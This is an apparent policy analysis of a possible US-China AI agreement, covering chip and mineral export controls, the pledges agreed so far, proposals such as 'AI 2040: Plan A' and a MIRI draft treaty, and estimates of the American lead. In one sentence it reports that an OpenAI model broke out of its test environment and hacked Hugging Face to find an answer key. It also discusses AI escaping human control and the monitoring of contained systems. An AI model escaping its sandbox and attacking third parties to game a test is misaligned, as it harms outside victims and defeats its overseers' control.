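# Would an AI agreement with China serve Washington? How to weigh the American lead, Chinese chipmaking and the race

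## Background: how the two countries came to restrict each other's technology

The United States and China develop most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI), and each restricts what the other can buy. Washington limits the sale of AI chips and the machines that make them, while Beijing limits the sale of minerals used in chips, magnets and weapons. The two governments have suspended some of these measures under a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, and they have begun to discuss the risks of AI. Any AI agreement would have to work alongside these restrictions, and might trade some of them away.

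### Chips and where they come from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Developers train these models with software that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on large amounts of text and other data. Training a model and running it for users both take compute, the computing power that AI chips in data centres supply. AI chips are processors built for this work, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series. Frontier developers link tens of thousands of them together, so a government that controls who gets the chips has some control over who can build the models.

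No country makes an AI chip alone. American firms, above all Nvidia, lead in design. Nvidia owns no chip factories and sends its designs to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the leading AI chips. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the processor and deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory, and Micron of the United States makes most of the rest. Foundries also need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. American and Japanese firms supply many of the other tools.

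China has companies at most of these stages. Huawei and Cambricon design AI chips, and SMIC is the largest Chinese foundry. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, put SMIC's capacity at about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of September 2026, roughly a tenth more than a year earlier. That figure covers all types of chips, so it is a poor measure of how many AI chips China can make. Xiang Ligang, a telecom analyst, told the newspaper that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

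In raw materials, China has the advantage over the United States. The US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

In 2014 China adopted a national policy of building a world-leading semiconductor industry at every stage of the supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Chip indigenisation, China's effort to design and make its own AI chips, memory and chipmaking tools, therefore began before the American chip controls, though the controls made it more urgent.

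### American controls, 2019 to 2024

Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale of goods, software or know-how to another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US controls discussed here. BIS began by restricting individual companies through a blacklist called the Entity List. Anyone who wants to sell controlled American technology to a listed company needs a licence, which BIS will usually refuse. BIS added Huawei, then known mainly for phones and telecoms equipment, in 2019. Hundreds of other Chinese firms followed, as Liu reported in *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure* (2025).

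Companies can get around a list of names fairly easily. In 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a consortium that included the Chinese government, and BIS has never listed Honor. A listed company could also buy from suppliers outside the United States. To stop that, BIS uses the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule reaches foundries in Taiwan and parts makers in Europe. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that the German engineering group Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay about $36 million for selling Huawei some $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software without a licence.

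On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls from specific companies to whole categories of goods. It began requiring licences to sell China advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips, even if the buyer was not on a blacklist. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, treat this as the decisive shift in American policy because it directly targeted the computing power that frontier AI depends on.

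BIS spent the next two years largely trying to close gaps in that rule. The 2022 test restricted a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data with other chips above a certain rate. Nvidia sold a version with a lower data rate in China as the H800, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on it. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS replaced the data-rate test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power per unit of area. The October 2023 rules also extended licensing to 43 countries through which chips might reach China. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), they covered more chipmaking tools too, apparently to match recent Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

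In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three kinds of software, and added about 140 more organisations to the Entity List. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the aim was to impair China's "ability to indigenise the production of advanced technologies" that threaten American security, according to Capacity Media's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment*. Her statement made explicit that the controls targeted China's own industry as well as its imports.

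On 15 January 2025 BIS issued the Biden administration's last large measure, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers with different access to AI chips and introduced the first export control on model weights, which applied to the most advanced closed models. Companies were to comply from 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying that it demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status, and told BIS not to enforce it.

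### Chinese counter-controls and the truce of October 2025

China first responded on a large scale in December 2024, the same month as the American chip controls. Its Commerce Ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened checks on graphite. It also banned the sale of all dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses, to American military users. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for the chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

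Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage. These metals go into the strong magnets used in car motors, missiles and many other products. In April 2025, after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China put export controls on seven of them. Shipments of rare earths and magnets stopped while China set up a licensing system. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a discussion among China specialists that autumn, wrote that even a brief curtailment had threatened to bring the American car industry to heel. Another thought the threat of a second stoppage was already making Washington more reluctant to tighten chip controls.

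Washington tightened its export controls anyway. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The rule addressed cases like Honor's, at least where the parent kept its stake, and according to Liu it could affect tens of thousands of companies. China's Commerce Ministry called it "extremely malicious". On 9 October Beijing broadened its rare earth controls and added controls on lithium battery materials. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff from 1 November.

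The two presidents stopped the escalation when they met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. China agreed to freeze the controls of 9 October for a year. The United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule and to halve its fentanyl-related tariff on Chinese goods to 10%, which by Trump's reckoning left the overall rate at about 47%. Both paused the port fees they were charging each other's ships. These terms appear in Reporter.gr's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία με ερωτηματικά*, which draws on CNBC. In November China also suspended until 27 November 2026 its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* (2025). Its ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

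The bargain did not cover the core American chip controls. Washington loosened one of them unilaterally in January 2026, when BIS began considering licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the truce was kept going by a tacit understanding that the United States would add no new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. Neither half of this understanding worked smoothly, and American officials complained repeatedly that rare earth magnets were arriving late and in smaller volumes than expected.

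In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce's November deadline, but only to 10 January 2027. Mary Lovely of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, quoted in Arab News' *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds*, said that Beijing would have liked a longer extension but that the Americans preferred a "short leash" because they were worried about the magnets. BIS then extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date, as DIGITIMES reported in *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026).

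### The rule of 16 November 2026

Three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule mainly covers renting remote access to advanced chips. (The administration's announcement uses the term "super intelligence" chips for AI chips in general.) As early reports said, the rule further restricted China's access to the best AI chips, but it did not end the licensing of H200 sales to China.

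From November 2023, sellers needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, a requirement that BIS restated in May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, 2026). The requirement did not apply when a Chinese developer rented time on chips that someone else owned, because no chips were transferred. A developer in Beijing could therefore still train a model on chips in Malaysia, for example.

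Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside China if they know it gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of compute. The same applies if the customer is a company from another country on an American list that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. This is too little compute to train a frontier model, though it might be enough for a start-up running a finished one.

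National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) goes through the other provisions:

- The control follows chips after delivery. A data centre that already rents to Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days from 19 November, so until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports.
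- Foundries and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip ordered by a Chinese designer falls outside the controls.
- The diffusion rule, unenforced since May 2025, is formally gone.

The rule also leaves openings. BIS will judge applications case by case, without a stated presumption of refusal. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show a customer, can qualify for an exclusion, and Chinese companies may still rent from data centres inside the United States. How much computing power China loses depends on enforcement, but the amount at stake is large. Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that overseas rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%.

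China's Commerce Ministry replied on 17 November that the rule went against understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, but made no progress on the dispute. Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting its pause on the minerals ban lapse, but on 24 November it extended the pause to 27 January.

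On 23 November BIS made its first additions to the Entity List since October 2025, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. Together the bills would tighten limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

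### Military use and containment

American officials justify the controls mainly by what the Chinese military could do with the technology. When BIS blacklisted 80 organisations in March 2025, it accused 27 Chinese ones of seeking American goods for military modernisation, including work on hypersonic weapons. A listing is only an accusation, and some of those listed dispute it. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, protested that its listing had no factual basis. The evidence is stronger in the case of Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, which admitted selling about $45 million worth of design tools, under an alias, to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2020. BIS links that university to supercomputers for nuclear weapons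 work.

Washington's other complaint is smuggling. In the best-known case, which is still open, American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, diverted some of them to China. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, along with the Alibaba subsidiary, which had lent it money. Megaspeed says it obeys American export law, and Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted a chip, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Reuters has also reported that a blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) notes.

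In Beijing the same record looks like containment, a policy of holding the whole country back. The best evidence for this view is the breadth of the controls. Since 2022 they have covered civilian as well as military buyers, and Raimondo's words in 2024 made Chinese self-sufficiency itself a target. In May 2025 BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips. China's Commerce Ministry called this an attempt to ban Chinese chips worldwide and an abuse of export controls to "restrain and suppress China", according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. American officials would answer that the army can later use chips bought to train commercial models, so controls limited to military buyers would have little effect. That may well be true, but it also means that Beijing would probably see containment even in a policy aimed only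 at the Chinese military.

Washington worries about depending on Chinese minerals much as Beijing worries about depending on American chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in April 2025 that foreign adversaries should not have "a chokehold on critical inputs" for the American economy and defence industry. Chinese experts describe the mineral controls as a matter of national security, and American officials say the same of the chip controls. But each government has suspended or relaxed some of its controls when it thought a deal or a sale was worth it, which makes it easier for the other to doubt that security was ever the reason.

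The November rule fits both accounts. The Commerce Department presents it as closing a loophole in restrictions that China already knew about. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, China's Foreign Ministry called it economic coercion. The ministry counts it as a new restriction during a truce. A year earlier, a contributor to the ChinaFile discussion had described the underlying beliefs: Americans think China means to displace the United States as the leading power, and the Chinese think Washington will try to thwart their technological progress whoever is president.

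## State which agreement is being judged

People in Washington who argue about "an AI agreement with China" may be thinking of very different agreements. The American and Chinese presidents have already agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and the United States gave up nothing by doing so. At the other extreme, some proposals would have both countries stop building stronger AI and open their data centres to foreign inspectors. An argument against one agreement often doesn't apply to another, so this section lists them from the least demanding to the most.

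### What the two governments have agreed so far

The first joint commitment on AI came in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and spoke of developing military AI prudently, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

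Washington gave up nothing, since it had already made the same pledge on its own in 2022. It gained a public commitment from China on the most important military decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. But the pledge covers only that decision. Both armed forces can still use AI in the systems that warn of an attack or help plan the response.

Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI in Beijing in May 2026 differ, and the official ones give the least detail. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and two new boards for trade and investment, but nothing on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) doesn't mention AI either, though it covers topics from Taiwan to student exchanges. Four days after that briefing, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had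 agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

In May 2026, both governments confirmed only that they would start talking again. American officials told journalists more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and Trump said that the leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by Chinese scholars, collects these statements. It adds that officials had held one earlier round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and never scheduled a second after Trump returned to office.

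When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House named the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. It said both leaders had agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, immediately said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

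It is unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November the two governments had still not said who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

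Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The guardrail Bessent later described concerns military AI. He told CNBC that humans must have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology must not act on its own in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

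These are two different rules. A drone that picks its own target would break the rule about "any" decision but might well comply with the one about "major" actions. The Pentagon presumably prefers the narrower reading. In September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi spoke more broadly of ensuring "that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military pledge would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

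So far, Washington has given up almost nothing and has received promises it could not easily enforce. The incident channel is probably the most useful item. An OpenAI model has already broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses the case in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have wanted to know within hours whether the American government was behind it.

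### Narrow deals on testing and misuse

Before he left for Shenzhen, Bessent said the new dialogue should also help the two countries share best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Developers test a model before release to find out, for example, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Under a deal on testing, officials or laboratories would exchange testing methods, but neither country would have to hold back a model because of the results.

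The United States would give away some know-how, because a good test for a dangerous ability shows how to draw that ability out and what American laboratories are worried about. In return, Chinese developers might catch more problems before release. Frudd quotes Bessent as saying that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". That is surely too sweeping, but if it is even partly right, Americans would benefit directly from better testing in China.

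The other narrow idea is the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent mentioned in May. The Fudan University scholars think it shifts the conversation from military rivalry to a threat both governments can acknowledge, such as criminals using a frontier model to disrupt the financial system. Each side would presumably guard its strongest models against theft and misuse, and warn the other about groups trying to get hold of them.

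That is easy to agree on in principle but awkward in practice, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately and train away its safeguards. To have much effect, a protocol would therefore have to stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models, even though free downloads help them win users abroad. American companies mostly keep their best weights private already, so the burden would fall mainly on China.

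Beijing would probably want something in exchange, and Bessent has not made the offer sound attractive. In May he said the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". The Fudan scholars read this as an ambition to compete over global norms.

### Opening up data centres without limiting them

A more demanding agreement would have each government tell the other where its large data centres are and how many chips it holds, but leave both free to build and train whatever they liked. People usually propose this as the first stage of something larger. The blog Continuations, which argues for a slowdown, would have governments declare data centres of a gigawatt or more, about the output of one nuclear reactor. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states declare their nuclear sites and the International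 Atomic Energy Agency checks the declarations. Governments could adopt the declarations without the slowdown.

The existence of the biggest sites is not secret, since a frontier data centre can cover as much ground as a small city. But the United States would disclose how many chips each site holds and which sites serve the military or the intelligence agencies, and would perhaps give up the right to keep Chinese inspectors out. An adversary could use this information to choose targets for sabotage.

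In return Washington would get a count of Chinese compute, which it now estimates from chip sales, factory output and guesses about smuggling. It would also have warning of a sudden build-up. If China turned out to have fewer chips than Washington feared, American officials would feel less need to hurry, which could calm the race. A higher count than they feared could speed it up.

Smuggled chips would be a problem for a transparency deal from the start. Beijing could hardly declare Nvidia processors that American law bars from China unless Washington promised not to prosecute the sellers. The deal might therefore need a partial amnesty for breaches of export controls, which Congress would dislike.

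### Full limits: *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the most detailed proposal for actual limits, came out on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo and five co-authors wrote it for the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described how a race with China might end in catastrophe. *AI 2040* also tells a story, running from 2027 to 2040, but presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

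The plan concerns superintelligence in the stricter sense of AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every task. In the story, it would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040. The president proposes the deal in 2029. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China accepts because it has many of the same fears about AI, and also because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

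The agreement would begin with the supply of new chips. The two governments would order the few firms that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and each country would send auditors to the other's factories. Alexander describes this as a tighter version of Washington's existing controls, with China as a partner in the auditing.

They then count the chips that already exist. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out the thresholds. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s, worth about $100 million, declare their purchases first. Within a year the count takes in every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100s' worth. Sales records fail to show where about 1% of the compute went, mostly because of smuggling and chips that owners have taken out of service. Analysts find half of the missing compute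 with the help of satellite images. For the rest, the two governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. By the end of 2029 each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI compute. (Alexander's own figure for the share of chips that the governments can track down is 98.5%.)

The chips go into licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. During the first year, nobody may train a new model. Companies can keep running existing models for their customers, and the two sides fit each other's data centres with devices that check for hidden training. Whether such devices would work is a large, separate question. Alexander expects the more advanced ones to take a year or two to develop.

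Research resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on model capability, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models and selling access to them, but they have to publish almost all of their research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this requirement central to the scheme and quotes the reasoning behind it: when one side dislikes something in the other's research, the two "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Since the algorithms are public and progress is slower, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

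In 2035, when AI has matched the top human experts in every field, the two governments stop raising the ceiling on AI capability. They do not need to trust AI completely at that level, because they can keep it in guarded data centres where people and other AI systems watch what it does, though these measures would not contain a superintelligence. The pause is meant to give researchers time to use these expert-level systems to help solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. In the story they have largely solved it by 2040, and regulators cautiously allow work towards superintelligence. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the pause could have gone on indefinitely if they had not.

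The plan also covers what happens if the agreement collapses. Compute keeps growing while the deal is in force, so a race that restarted in 2034 would be faster than the one the deal had stopped, with perhaps ten or a hundred times as many chips. The plan is meant to make both countries lose the new chips in that case, so the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Each government could then destroy or disable the other's machines without bombing the other's territory. This is the strangest term in the plan, and one of the hardest to imagine an American president signing.

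The paper does not predict that the deal will make Americans poorer. In its economic model, real GDP grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, because expert-level AI is enough to transform the economy. That figure is unreliable, but it shows that a "slowdown" here still means very fast growth.

The United States would, however, give up its lead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A would attract Beijing by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. Those are "precisely the concessions most likely to make the agreement unacceptable in Washington". A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would be unacceptable to Beijing, which would see it as containment.

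Friedman is right that Plan A would sacrifice the American lead, and Plan A is open about this: spreading AI widely is one of its four principles. It argues that a lead is worth little to a country that cannot control what it builds. Kokotajlo thinks that if the race continues, AI systems are more likely than not to escape human control, and would still put the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. Giving up the lead is reasonable for a reader who accepts those odds, but a reader who thinks the danger is small would be giving up a great deal for little benefit. Hamamoto reports that its authors give the plan only a 3–15% chance of happening. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

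### Full limits: a treaty that halts development

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a stricter proposal than Plan A in November 2025. Plan A allows AI to improve under a rising ceiling until 2035. The MIRI draft treaty would stop dangerous advances immediately and sets no date for resuming them. Development could continue only once it no longer risked catastrophe.

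Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that banned training runs above a certain size, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during training. To enforce this limit, the parties would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. The agreement would also ban research that makes AI more dangerous, because better algorithms would otherwise gradually let developers do more with the compute they were still allowed. People could keep using today's AI applications.

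The two proposals rest on different views of how dangerous superintelligence is. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher described the treaty's purpose as pausing AI development altogether. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, opens with alarm that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". If that is the likely result, it matters little which country builds superintelligence first.

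MIRI acknowledges that its proposed treaty would cede the American lead in AI and that inspections might leak sensitive information. It also expects that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that everyone would go without the benefits of better AI. It sees some risk that governments would abuse their powers under the treaty, though less than on the current path. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it thinks racing to superintelligence would be worse.

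Under the treaty, the American lead would disappear because both sides would stop, and American companies could no longer use their far larger stock of chips to train stronger models. Plan A instead lets Chinese companies catch up with American ones. China would gain less from the treaty than from Plan A, since it would receive no American algorithms.

Supporters of the two approaches also disagree about how long a halt could last. Alexander gives three reasons for wanting to finish within a decade or two. First, arms control agreements tend to break down. Russia suspended its part in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Second, a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could secretly reach superintelligence after somewhat more than a decade. Third, chips and algorithms improve every year, so a university's computers may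 eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and then nobody could check compliance. Defenders of a longer halt reply that the parties could destroy many of the existing chips, so any renewed race would start from further back. That would allow more time, but American companies have spent far more than Chinese ones on the hardware that would be destroyed.

### What each type would cost Washington

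An agreement that sets limits requires far more of both sides than one that only provides transparency. The objection that a deal would give China the lead applies to Plan A or the draft treaty, since a hotline or an exchange of testing methods would barely affect the American lead. The Shenzhen pledge is weak evidence that Beijing would accept inspectors in its data centres, because it required so little of either side.

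| Type of agreement | What each side would do | What Washington would give up | What Washington would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges and an incident channel (agreed 2024–2026) | Keep humans in charge of nuclear and major military decisions; warn the other of serious AI incidents | Almost nothing | A Chinese commitment that is hard to enforce; less chance of mistaking an accident for an attack |
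| Shared testing practice | Exchange methods for testing models before release | Some technical know-how | Chinese models with fewer undetected dangers |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors | Guard the strongest models; share warnings about criminals and terrorists | Little directly, but probably a concession to Beijing in return | Fewer powerful models that anyone can download and misuse |
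| Transparency about large data centres | Declare sites and chip numbers, perhaps admit inspectors | Secrecy about its own compute; perhaps penalties for past smuggling | A count of Chinese compute and early warning of a build-up |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | License and count chips, open data centres and research, raise capability together, pause at the level of top human experts | Its lead, its research secrets and sole control over its new data centres | About ten more years to make superintelligence safe; the same limits on China |
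| MIRI draft treaty | Ban large training runs and dangerous research, with no end date | Its lead and the benefits of more capable AI; heavy losses for industry and investors | A halt to superintelligence in both countries for as long as the treaty holds |

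## Measure the American lead and how long it would last

If the American lead in AI will last, Washington can wait, because next year it would bargain from the same position or a better one. If the lead is fading, it seems wiser to trade it for Chinese concessions while it still has value. Both arguments depend on an estimate of the lead, and published estimates range from a few weeks to two years.

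Trump gave the highest estimate of the American lead, one to two years, in September 2026. McGuire, who ran policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, put it at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, shortly before the Beijing summit in May. The AI Futures Project uses an estimate of four to eight months, and in April the writer Sebastian Mallaby spoke of a few months. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates three to twelve months, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of its report *Red Lines*.

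Most of these figures describe the raw lead, which is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. The raw lead depends on which models and abilities one compares, and it doesn't measure how long China would need to catch up if American companies stopped.

### Released models

The best evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks given to many models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score. Every model that has led on that score since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. The comparison includes models as recent as December 2025.

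The US government does its own testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), using a method from school examinations that treats each model as a student and each task as a question. The method gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. After fitting these scores to thousands of results, CAISI can find when an American model first had the ability that a Chinese model has now.

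CAISI (2026) applied this to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models to draw the trend, and found it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months because they came from a different choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included tasks that outsiders could not have trained on. On one of these, rewriting a program in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across all the tests, the fitted scores imply that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

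Two months later the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, released by the Beijing company Z.ai on 16 June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model from February, a lag of four months.

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third on its index, within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led with 60. The top three models came from three different companies. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

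That judgement was soon out of date. By mid-September newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. This 18-point gap can't be compared directly with July's three-point gap, because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between. But even in July, Kimi K3's ranking overstated its ability. The joint British and American government *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind overall, and at least four.

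Reports that give the gap as a percentage make it look much smaller. Stanford University's yearly AI Index had the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026 (Wilkins 2026, *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*). In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 9% in May, because DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's scored 83.4 (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). A gap of a few points can hide a long lag when a test has become too easy. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved nearly the same share of one set of competition mathematics problems, 98.6% and 99.5%, but scored 42% and 80% on the program-rewriting test.

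SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, gives an example of how this misleads people. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so China appeared to have closed the gap. But OpenAI had already released o1-preview in September, the first of a new type of model that reasons at length before it answers. Testers switched to harder benchmarks, and the gap opened again.

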